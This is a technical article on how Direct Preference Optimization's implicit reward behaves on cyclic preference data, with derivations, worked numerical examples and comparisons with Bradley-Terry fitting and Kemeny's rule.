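# DPO's implicit reward on cyclic preferences

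## How DPO defines an implicit reward, and why its differences cancel around a cycle

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgments of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to pursue the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgments, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give responses with a high predicted reward. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss similar to logistic regression's. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, at controlling sentiment, summarising forum posts and answering single questions.

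DPO still has an implicit reward. The log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving a response and the original model's probability of giving it works as a score for that response. Because each response has one score, all the responses to a prompt fall in a single order. Human preferences can't always be ordered this way, because people, or groups of people, sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

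### Preference pairs and win probabilities

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The model being trained is the policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Rafailov and colleagues use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference or, when they don't have one, first fine-tune a model on only the preferred responses.

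Annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, so a theory of the labels has to deal in probabilities. Write p_AB for the probability that A beats B, so that p_BA = 1 − p_AB. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a scalar reward r and that

p_AB = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under Bradley-Terry, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance. The inverse of the logistic function σ converts a win probability p into its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal the reward gap.

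One argument for this form is based on the choice axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing an item from a subset equals the probability of choosing it from the full set, divided by the total probability of choosing any item in the subset from the full set. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows when the subset has two items.

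### From the reward to the loss

The derivation of DPO starts from the objective that RLHF maximises. Given a reward r, find the policy with the highest value of

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, multiplied by a coefficient β > 0.

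This problem has an exact solution. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this definition for r, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r). The policy π appears only in the second part. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π_r itself: the reference policy with each response weighted up or down according to its reward.

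As a recipe this is of little use, because Z(x) runs over every possible response and nobody can compute it cheaply. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula round instead. Taking logs gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

so the reward is a log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

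u_AB = β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)).

Each half of this expression is an implicit reward, and u is the implicit reward gap. DPO replaces the optimal policy with the policy being trained and fits it by maximum likelihood. The loss on a pair is −log σ(u), where u is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

At the start of training, π and π_ref are identical, so every gap is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.693. The loss falls towards zero as u grows and rises almost linearly as u becomes very negative. Its slope is −σ(−u), so a pair that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin gets nearly full weight in the gradient, while a pair that it ranks correctly by a wide margin gets almost none. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the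 language model degenerate.

The derivation assumes that the policy can take any form and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) spells out these assumptions and proves that the exact link between the DPO loss and the RLHF objective no longer holds when training is constrained, for example by early stopping or weight decay. In practice, training is always constrained in some form.

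Given those assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly what an explicit scalar reward can, up to a function of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by such a function. Equivalent rewards produce the same win probabilities and the same optimal policy, and every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β log(π/π_ref). Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) show in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that if the win probabilities come from some scalar utility, then at the global minimum of the DPO loss the implicit reward gap between any two responses equals the difference in their utilities. No such utility exists when preferences are cyclic.

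### The sum around a loop

Take three responses to the same prompt and write s(y) for the implicit reward of response y. Then

u_AB + u_BC + u_CA = [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0.

The proof doesn't depend on the training data, the loss or the quality of the fit, so the result holds for a policy before training, during training and after convergence.

Suppose a policy makes A 1.5 times as probable as the reference policy does, B half as probable and C twice as probable. The ratio of policy probability to reference probability is then 3 times as large for A as for B, 1/4 as large for B as for C, and 4/3 as large for C as for A. The product of these three factors is 1, whose log is zero. Other ratios would give other factors with the same product.

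The gap from A to C is therefore the same whether one computes it directly, adds the steps through B, or goes through any number of other responses. This property is called path independence, and a function such as s, which gives each response one number and so determines every gap, is called a potential. Altitude is a familiar example, because the climbs and descents cancel on any walk that ends where it began.

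Path independence requires much less than the derivation of DPO does. It needs only that both policies give each response a positive probability, so that s(y) is finite. The constraints that concern Hu and colleagues therefore do not affect it. The three gaps must all be measured with the same weights, because a gap measured before a training update may not cancel with two measured after it.

The score differences cancel around the cycle even when A, B and C differ in length. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so s(y) is β times a sum of token-level log-ratios. This sum doesn't depend on the other response in the comparison, so A has the same score when compared with B as when compared with C. If each score were divided by the length of its response, the differences would still cancel, because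 each response would still have a single score. To break the identity, A's score would have to depend on which response it was compared with.

The term β log Z(x) cancels within each pairwise gap, and adding it back to all three implicit rewards leaves the gaps unchanged, so it is not why the gaps cancel around the cycle. An explicit reward model has no Z(x), but its gaps also cancel around the cycle because it too gives each response one number. The same is true of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, both losses depend on the policy only through the log-ratio gap.

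### Which win probabilities a scalar reward can fit

A scalar reward, and therefore a policy, can reproduce three win probabilities exactly if and only if their log odds sum to zero around the cycle. The condition is necessary because the reward gaps must equal the log odds, and the gaps sum to zero. To show that it is also sufficient, write ℓ_AB for the log odds of A over B, and suppose that ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0. Set r(C) = 0, r(B) = ℓ_BC and r(A) = ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC. The first two comparisons fit by construction, and the third fits because r(C) − r(A) = −(ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC) = ℓ_CA. The policy π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z has exactly these gaps.

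In terms of the probabilities themselves, the condition is that the three odds multiply to 1, or

p_AB·p_BC·p_CA = p_BA·p_CB·p_AC.

This is Luce's product rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, credit the characterisation of binary choice by this rule to Luce and Suppes (1965). Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call it the pairwise form of Luce's 1959 axiom. The axiom and the rule are closely related but differ in content. When the data contain only choices between two options, the axiom imposes no condition, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note, whereas the product rule does. When the data include larger menus, the product rule is no longer sufficient.

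Under this rule, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 7/3 and 3/2, their product is 3.5, and A must beat C 77.8% of the time. Bakshi and colleagues test such predictions on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Based on the two models' results against shared opponents, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes. The observed log-odds are 0.61, while the chain through other models gives 0.42. The log-odds therefore don't add as the rule requires, even though the preferences form no cycle here, since the larger model wins on either figure. The votes compare whole models over many prompts, while a DPO reward scores one response to one prompt, so Bakshi and colleagues offer the consequence for reward models only as a hypothesis.

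For more than three responses, the comparisons form a graph with a point for each response and a line for each pair that annotators compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026, Proposition 1) proves that if this graph is connected and every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a scalar reward can reproduce all the win probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every directed cycle. The reward is then unique up to an added constant. One can construct it by giving one response the value 0 and adding log odds along a path to each of the others. Because the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, any two paths to the same response give the same value.

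The criterion is more demanding when the comparison graph has more independent loops. A connected graph with n responses and m compared pairs has m − n + 1 of them, so three responses compared in all three ways give one loop, and four responses compared in all six ways give three. If annotators compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the graph is a chain with no loops, and any two win probabilities satisfy the criterion. Many datasets have no loops either. For example, Hu and colleagues mention public preference datasets with just two responses and one label for each prompt, so no single prompt can contain a cycle. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the data determine how rewards compare within each piece but not across pieces, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show for choice experiments in general.

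The restriction to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 matters because a response that wins every time has infinite log odds, and a sum with infinite terms of both signs is undefined. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm do without the restriction. Their General Product Rule covers loops of any length and requires the two products to be equal only when both options in each menu have some chance of being selected. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, no comparison meets that condition, so the rule doesn't constrain the loop. The loop therefore counts as consistent with a version of Luce's model that can remove options from a menu. DPO cannot remove options, because σ(u) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every finite gap u. The policy must assign a finite gap to each of the three comparisons, and the three gaps must sum to zero.

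### Recorded cycles, majority cycles and nonzero cycle sums

A "cycle" can refer to recorded labels, majorities or log odds, and data can be cyclic in one of these but not in another.

A dataset contains a hard-label cycle when it records A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, each with a definite winner. Such a cycle can arise by chance, without unusual preferences. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, there are eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive by chance. A clear difference in quality makes cycles rarer but still possible. With the win probabilities of 70%, 60% and 77.8% from the earlier example, the cycle A≻B, B≻C, C≻A has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.222, or 9.3%, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.778, also 9.3%. These match because each side of the product rule is the probability of recording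 a cycle in one of the two directions. A scalar reward therefore allows intransitive records as long as both directions are equally likely. When DPO trains on a single hard-label cycle with equal weights, its loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero.

In a majority cycle, each response beats the next with probability above one half. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses an example in which every response beats its successor with probability 2/3. Each step has log odds of log 2, so the cycle sum, the total of the log odds around the loop, is 3 log 2, about 2.08. Such a cycle can arise even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. The log odds around a majority cycle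 are all positive, so their sum is never zero and no scalar reward fits.

The sum can also differ from zero when the majorities form a consistent ranking. Xing constructs a case with log odds of ε for A over B, 5ε for B over C and ε for A over C, where ε is a small positive number. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the log odds around the loop are ε, 5ε and −ε, which add up to 5ε. With ε = 0.4, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A scalar reward that fitted both would have A beating C 92% of the time, not 60%. In Xing's account, the three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the annotators notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other two. Anyone who searched these data for majority cycles would find none and might wrongly conclude that a scalar reward could fit them.

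The following cases assume one independent label for each pair.

| Probability that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Cycle sum | Majority cycle? | Chance of recording A≻B, B≻C, C≻A | Chance of the reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | No | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 70%, 60%, 22.2% | 0 | No | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 59.9%, 88.1%, 40.1% (Xing, ε = 0.4) | 2.00 | No | 21.2% | 2.9% |
| 66.7%, 66.7%, 66.7% (Dong and colleagues) | 2.08 | Yes | 29.6% | 3.7% |

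The fourth column divided by the fifth equals e raised to the cycle sum. This ratio is 1 in the first two rows, about 7.4 in the third and 8 in the last. By this measure, the last two rows are almost equally far from anything a scalar reward can produce, although only one of them contains a majority cycle.

Some DPO loss always remains on data like these, and it has two sources. The first is the noise floor, the average loss of a predictor that gave the exact win probability for every pair. It remains because individual labels vary, and no method can go below it. The second is the inconsistency loss, the additional loss of the best scalar reward. It can arise because reward differences must sum to zero around every cycle, while the true log odds may not. On a connected graph, the inconsistency loss is zero exactly when the true log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

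Dong and colleagues divide the loss for reward models in the same way, but use different names. Their Bayes-optimal loss is the noise floor. Their "agreement cost" is the inconsistency loss when the reward is the best possible one and the model's internal representation keeps all the responses distinct. They state that the decomposition also applies to DPO.

A cycle of hard labels isn't enough to determine how much of the remaining loss comes from noise and how much from inconsistency. All of it is inconsistency if annotators would give the same three labels every time, and all of it is noise if the labels were coin flips between equally good responses. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated votes on the same pairs.

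## Three equally weighted comparisons that form a cycle

The smallest cyclic dataset has one prompt, three responses and three labels, A≻B, B≻C and C≻A, each counted once. DPO learns no preference from it. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities for the three responses are in the same proportions as the reference policy's. Training normally starts from the reference policy, so the loss is already at its minimum before the first update.

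### Why the loss can't fall below log 2

Write f(u) = −log σ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) for the loss on one comparison. The mean loss on the cycle is

L = [f(u_AB) + f(u_BC) + f(u_CA)] / 3.

The function f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. The three gaps sum to zero, so their average is zero, and

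L ≥ f(0) = log 2, about 0.693 nats (units of natural logarithm).

Because f is strictly convex, L equals log 2 only if the three gaps are equal. Since the gaps sum to zero, they must then all be zero, and any other policy has a higher loss. The earlier example policy multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by 1.5, 0.5 and 2. With β = 1, its three losses are 0.288, 1.609 and 0.560, which average 0.819.

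When all three gaps are zero, the policy has multiplied the reference probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor. If the reference gives A a probability of 2% and B and C 1% each, the trained policy still makes A twice as probable as B or C. This holds for every β, because β only rescales the gaps, which are all zero.

The loss does not determine the common factor. Probabilities of 20%, 10% and 10% give a loss of exactly log 2, and so do 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.01%. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) includes an undetermined constant in its three-response example for the same reason. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the data cover every response the policy can give, so the probabilities of the compared responses must add up to one. A language model can give many other responses, and probability can move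 between them and the triple without changing this loss.

The result also follows from counting wins. The loss on A≻B equals log(e^s(A) + e^s(B)) − s(A), where s is the implicit reward. The first term is the same whichever response won, and the second subtracts the winner's implicit reward. For a given set of compared pairs, the labels therefore affect the total loss only through the number of wins each response has. Every response has one win in both the cycle and the reverse cycle (B≻A, C≻B and A≻C), so these opposite datasets give the same loss for every policy.

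At the optimum, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its recorded number. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives a general form of this condition, in which each comparison is weighted by how often it is sampled. In the cycle, each response appears in two comparisons and wins one. With equal scores, its predicted number of wins is half per comparison, which also adds up to one.

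The condition fails when the wins are uneven. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) works through a cycle in which a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The reference policy again has a mean loss of log 2 for every β, which is lower than the loss of the minimax winner, a random mix of responses that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. But the reference policy does not minimise the loss, because b wins 1.3 of its two comparisons on average and a wins only 0.7, so giving b a higher score lowers the loss.

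Minimising the loss on the equal cycle also conflicts with ranking as many pairs correctly as possible. The minimiser gives all three responses the same score, with a loss of log 2 (about 0.693), so it ranks no pair correctly if a correct ranking requires the winner to have a strictly higher score. A policy that scores A 0.1 above B and B 0.1 above C ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but its loss is slightly higher, at 0.696.

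### The gradient at the start of training

For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

−β·σ(s(l) − s(w))·[∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)],

where ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to all the network's parameters. At the start every score is zero and every weight σ(s(l) − s(w)) is 1/2. The gradient of the mean loss on the cycle is therefore

−(β/6)·{[∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)] + [∇log π(B) − ∇log π(C)] + [∇log π(C) − ∇log π(A)]} = 0.

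The comparison with B pushes A up, and the comparison with C pushes A down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way. This holds for any network architecture or size, because the same vector is added and subtracted for each response. If one batch contains all three comparisons with equal weights, gradient descent does not change the policy.

On this dataset, correct code should produce a loss curve that stays flat at 0.693, which would normally suggest a bug or a learning rate that is far too low. The cancellation is exact only if the network gives the same output each time it processes a response. Dropout would make the outputs vary, because it switches off random parts of the network during training.

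### Training on one comparison at a time

If each batch contains only one comparison, no other comparison offsets the first update. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses DPO through single gradient-descent steps of this kind, with a small learning rate. In a simplified model, the three scores are free parameters, and each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by 0.2·σ(−u), where u is the winner's score minus the loser's.

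| After the update on | s(A) | s(B) | s(C) | Mean loss on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| A≻B | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0 | 0.6956 |
| B≻C | 0.100 | 0.005 | −0.105 | 0.6958 |
| C≻A | −0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.6932 |

The first update improves the fit to A≻B but worsens the fit to the other two comparisons by more. By the end of the pass, the scores have nearly returned to zero. They don't return exactly, because later updates have slightly larger weights, since the earlier updates have left C well below A by the time C≻A comes up.

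If the passes continue in the same order, the scores settle into a rotation in which the response that has just lost is about 0.105 below the other two, which are tied. Each comparison then comes up just after its winner has lost. A program that recorded the loss on each comparison before updating on it would therefore report about 0.747, higher than at the start, even though the policy is very close to the best possible one. At small learning rates, this gap is proportional to the learning rate, so it disappears if the rate decays to zero. With shuffled data, the scores fluctuate around zero instead.

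In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update on A≻B also changes the probabilities of C and of unrelated responses. The small net change left after each pass can shift the total probability of A, B and C, and the loss on these three comparisons does not correct that shift.

### A pull towards the reference

The triple has no effect on its own, but it does have one when other data move the same responses. For small gaps,

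f(u) = log 2 − u/2 + u²/8 − …,

and the linear terms cancel when summed around the cycle. What remains is

L ≈ log 2 + (1/8) × the mean squared gap.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same expansion for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. It calls the linear term "preference optimization", because it favours winners over losers, and the squared term "offline regularization", because it keeps the policy close to the reference. The linear terms cancel around the cycle and the squared terms remain, so the three labels act only as a regulariser.

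Suppose that training on other prompts has raised A's score by 1 and left B and C at zero. The approximation puts the loss on the cycle at 0.776, and the exact value is 0.773. A's win over B now has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, while its defeat by C has a weight of 0.73. The net effect pushes A down and B and C up. Deleting the triple from a mixed dataset would therefore make a difference, even though its gradient is zero at the first step, because the triple resists any change in the relative probabilities of A, B and C.

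The strength of the pull toward the reference policy depends on β. Doubling A's probability relative to B and C, compared with the reference, adds about 0.04 to the loss if β = 1 but only about 0.0004 if β = 0.1. The pull also has a maximum strength, because for large gaps in implicit reward the loss grows in proportion to the gap rather than to its square. Enough contrary evidence from other comparisons can therefore overcome it.

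This offline regulariser averages a squared penalty over the responses in the dataset, whereas Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty in RLHF has the same gradient as a squared penalty averaged over the policy's own responses. The cycle's penalty therefore applies to A, B and C even if the policy almost never gives them, and does not directly restrain changes to other responses. In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the KL and offline penalties rose and fell together while the policy stayed near the reference, but less closely as it moved away.

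### Reversing one label

If the third label is A≻C instead of C≻A, the data form a ranking, with two wins for A, one for B and none for C. At the start of training, the two pushes on B still cancel, but both pushes on A are upward and both on C are downward.

The gaps on the three comparisons are u_AB, u_BC and their sum, and all three can be positive at once. The mean loss is 0.251 if u_AB and u_BC are both 1, and 0.0045 if they are both 5. The loss tends to zero as the gaps grow without limit, but no policy with finite gaps reaches zero, so there is no minimiser.

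Tang and colleagues use this dataset, taken from the work that introduced IPO, to show that DPO keeps raising the probability of the top response for any value of β. The parameter β determines only how a given gap translates into probabilities. With β = 0.1, a gap of 5 between A and B means the policy has multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by e^50. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes the same behaviour at the other end of the ranking, where DPO drives the log weight of a response that never wins to minus infinity. This happens whether or not the dataset compares the top and bottom responses.

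One label therefore determines whether the policy stays at the reference or moves away from it without limit. This assumes that training continues until convergence. A short run on the ranking would stop at a finite gap that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Other cycles and other losses

Jensen's inequality gives the same result for longer cycles. If each of n responses beats the next and the last beats the first, the n gaps sum to zero, so the mean loss is at least log 2, with equality only when every gap is zero. The same minimum applies to any set of equally weighted comparisons in which every response wins as often as it loses, because the gradient terms for each response cancel at the start of training, when every gap is zero, and the loss is convex in the implicit rewards.

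The shortest cycle has two responses and two contradictory labels, A≻B and B≻A. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) shows that if a proportion α of raters prefer A, the optimal policy's probability ratio of A to B is the reference model's ratio multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). When raters split evenly, this factor is 1 for every β, so the optimal policy keeps the reference ratio.

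*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a weakness of DPO, because the policy learns to treat the two responses as equally good however strong the regularisation. But equal rewards are the correct Bradley-Terry fit to a genuine 50–50 split. Nath and colleagues also found that both responses have equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset rated by a language model. If such a pair has only one recorded winner in training, DPO has no opposing label to balance it and will push the two responses' rewards apart.

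Label smoothing is a common defence against wrong labels. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, and replaces the loss f(u) with (1 − ε)·f(u) + ε·f(−u), which equals f(u) + εu. Around a cycle the extra terms sum to zero, so smoothing does not change the loss of any policy. But it does change the result for the ranking A≻B, B≻C, A≻C, where the loss with ε = 0.1 has a finite minimiser with gaps of about 1.63 between neighbours.

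Adding a margin raises the minimum loss. SimPO, a variant of DPO, requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a target margin γ, which gives a loss of f(u − γ). The average of u − γ over a cycle is −γ, so by Jensen's inequality the mean loss is at least f(−γ) = log(1 + e^γ), which is 1.313 when γ = 1. As before, the loss reaches this minimum when all the scores are equal. The three gaps in a cycle can't all be positive, so they can't all meet the margin.

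With the margin added to DPO, equal scores still mean that the policy keeps the reference ratios. SimPO has no reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives SimPO's score as β times the log probability of the response divided by the response's length. On a cycle, SimPO's loss is therefore lowest when A, B and C have the same average log probability per token. The model will rarely start with equal averages, so a cyclic triple can move a SimPO policy from its starting point but would leave a DPO policy in place.

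*SimPO* (2024) found that on ordinary data, a larger γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly. As γ increased, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions, first rose and then fell.

### Coin flips that form a cycle

If the labels are independent, the bound on the loss implies that no scalar reward can give a cycle in either direction a probability above 1/4, which is its probability under fair coin flips. A scalar reward gives the three recorded labels a probability of e^(−3L), which is at most 1/8 because L is at least log 2. The same limit applies to the reverse cycle, so the total is at most 1/4.

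One cyclic triple is therefore almost no evidence against a scalar reward. In Dong and colleagues' example, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, and the labels form a cycle a third of the time. Observing one cycle favours these cyclic preferences over coin flips by only 4 to 3.

Many triples can be more informative. Among 1,000 independent triples, coin flips would produce about 250 cycles, with a standard deviation of 14, while the example from Dong and colleagues would produce about 333. A rate clearly above a quarter would be evidence against scalar rewards. A lower rate would not support them, because Xing's example, which no scalar reward fits, produces cycles about 24% of the time.

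Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's recorded choice as a preference that everyone shares. When a preference is certain, the optimal ratio between the two responses is infinite, but a single label can't establish that certainty. DPO uses the same loss in both cases. If three responses are equally good and each label is a coin flip, DPO gives the right answer only when the labels form a cycle. Every other outcome is a ranking, and the loss then pushes the responses apart without limit.

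## A cycle in which one comparison is repeated

Suppose the data record A≻B twice, and B≻C and C≻A once each. DPO then moves away from the reference policy, raising A's implicit reward, lowering B's and leaving C's exactly halfway between them. The learned order is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three distinct preferences, while the order A, B, C would contradict only one.

### Solving for the gaps

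The mean loss over the four labels is

L = [2f(u_AB) + f(u_BC) + f(u_CA)] / 4,

where f(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) as before and the three gaps sum to zero. At the minimum, increasing one gap slightly and decreasing another by the same amount can't lower the loss, so all three terms must have the same slope. The slope of f is −σ(−u). If n_i is the number of labels on comparison i, the condition is therefore

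n_i·σ(−u_i) = λ for every i,

with one value of λ for the whole loop. In this case, 2σ(−u_AB) = σ(−u_BC) = σ(−u_CA) = λ.

B≻C and C≻A each have one label, so their gaps are equal. Call this shared gap v, which makes u_AB = −2v. Writing x = e^v turns the condition into the cubic equation

2x³ + x² − 1 = 0,

whose only positive root is x ≈ 0.657. The solution is

λ ≈ 0.603, u_AB ≈ 0.839, u_BC = u_CA ≈ −0.420.

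Training lowers the mean loss from 0.693 to 0.642, a reduction of about 7%. The fitted probability is 70% for A≻B and 40% each for B≻C and C≻A. Together, the four labels have a probability of 7.7% under the best scalar reward and 6.25% under coin flips.

The value of λ also determines which labels the policy follows. A gap is positive when σ(−u_i) is below one half, which requires n_i to exceed 2λ, or about 1.21. The policy therefore follows a comparison that has two labels but not one that has a single label.

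### Why C ends up above B

The order follows from the earlier condition that, at the minimum of the loss, each response's expected number of wins equals its observed number. This condition holds because the derivative of the total loss with respect to s(A) is the sum of A's fitted win probabilities minus A's observed number of wins, and this derivative is zero at the minimum.

Statisticians have long known this property of the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit it to a 1979 paper by Fienberg.

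| Response | Comparisons | Observed wins | Expected wins at the reference | Expected wins at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 × 0.698 + 0.603 = 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 × 0.302 + 0.397 = 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.603 + 0.397 = 1 |

At the reference policy, A has won half a comparison more than expected and B half a comparison less, so the first gradient step pushes A up and B down. C has won as often as expected, so it gets no push.

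C wins one of its two comparisons, so its fitted chances of beating A and of beating B must add up to 1. Its implicit reward must therefore be halfway between those of A and B. When A's reward is higher than B's, this places C below A and above B, which contradicts both labels that involve C.

Because only the number of wins matters, DPO can't distinguish these labels from A≻B, B≻A, A≻C and C≻B. Both datasets compare the same pairs and give A two wins and B and C one each, so every policy has the same loss on both. The best order for the alternative labels is A, C, B, which contradicts only B≻A, while every other order contradicts at least two labels. DPO learns the same order from the original labels, though it fits them much less well.

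A standard fitting procedure, which Hunter (2004) traces to Zermelo in 1929 in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, makes this dependence on wins explicit. It gives each response i a positive strength γ_i, equal to the exponential of its score. It then repeatedly replaces each strength with the response's number of wins divided by the sum of 1/(γ_i + γ_j) over its comparisons, where j is the opponent in each. Starting from strengths of 1, the first step gives A 1.33, C 1 and B 0.67, which is already the final order. The ratio of A's strength to B's is 2 after one step, 2.24 after two and 2.29 after three, and converges to 2.31.

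However, the number of wins does not always determine the order. B and C have one win each but different scores, because B was in three comparisons and C was in two. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo proved that the fitted strengths have the same order as the total numbers of wins when every pair meets equally often and the fit has a finite solution. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe the Bradley-Terry optimum as equivalent to the Borda ranking, a voting rule that in effect orders candidates by their average performance against all the others. That equivalence also requires balanced comparisons. If each pair counted equally here, all three responses would tie, with one win in two comparisons each.

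Removing the duplicate record would balance the cycle and return the policy to the reference. Whether the duplicate should be removed depends on where the second label came from. The repetition is evidence about the strength of the preference if two annotators independently preferred A to B, but not if someone copied a row by accident. DPO moves A and B apart by the same amount in both cases.

### The order that contradicts the fewest labels

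Another way to deal with a cycle is to choose the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. This is Kemeny's rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015) traces the approach to work by Kemeny in 1959 and by Kemeny and Snell in 1962 that defined a distance between rankings and used it to define a consensus. Beaudoin and Swartz, in *A Computationally Intensive Ranking System for Paired Comparison Data*, apply the same idea directly to pairwise data by searching for the ranking that agrees with the most preferences.

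For the four labels in the example, the six possible orders compare as follows.

| Order | Contradicted labels | Number contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C≻A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B≻C | 1 |
| A, C, B (DPO) | B≻C, C≻A | 2 |
| B, C, A | A≻B twice | 2 |
| B, A, C | A≻B twice, C≻A | 3 |
| C, B, A | A≻B twice, B≻C | 3 |

Kemeny's rule leaves a tie between the orders A, B, C and C, A, B. Both place A above B, but the first places C last and the second places C first. DPO places C in the middle, giving the order A, C, B. This order contradicts two labels, C over A and B over C, while each of the tied orders contradicts only one of them.

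DPO does this because its loss depends on the size of each error as well as the number of errors. The other two gaps must offset the gap of 0.839 in favour of A over B. Because f is convex, two errors of 0.420 give a lower loss than one error of 0.839 and a gap of zero. But the difference is small. If a policy may not place C above B, the lowest mean loss it can approach is 0.651, which is 0.009 above the unrestricted minimum. Near that limit, it can rank three of the four labels correctly instead of two.

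The two rules also rest on different assumptions about labelling errors. If there is a true order and every label has the same chance, below one half, of contradicting it, the most probable order is the one with the fewest contradictions, which is the order Kemeny's rule picks. Under Bradley-Terry, errors are more common between responses of similar quality, so two contradicted labels between close neighbours can be more plausible than one between responses that are far apart. The labels alone don't show whether annotators make most of their mistakes on close calls or make them equally often on all comparisons.

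DPO and Kemeny's rule can also agree on a cycle. If B≻C also appears twice in the data, then A wins two of its three comparisons, B two of four and C one of three. DPO learns the order A, B, C, with a gap of 0.528 between neighbours. Kemeny's rule picks the same order because it contradicts only one label, C≻A, while every other order contradicts at least two.

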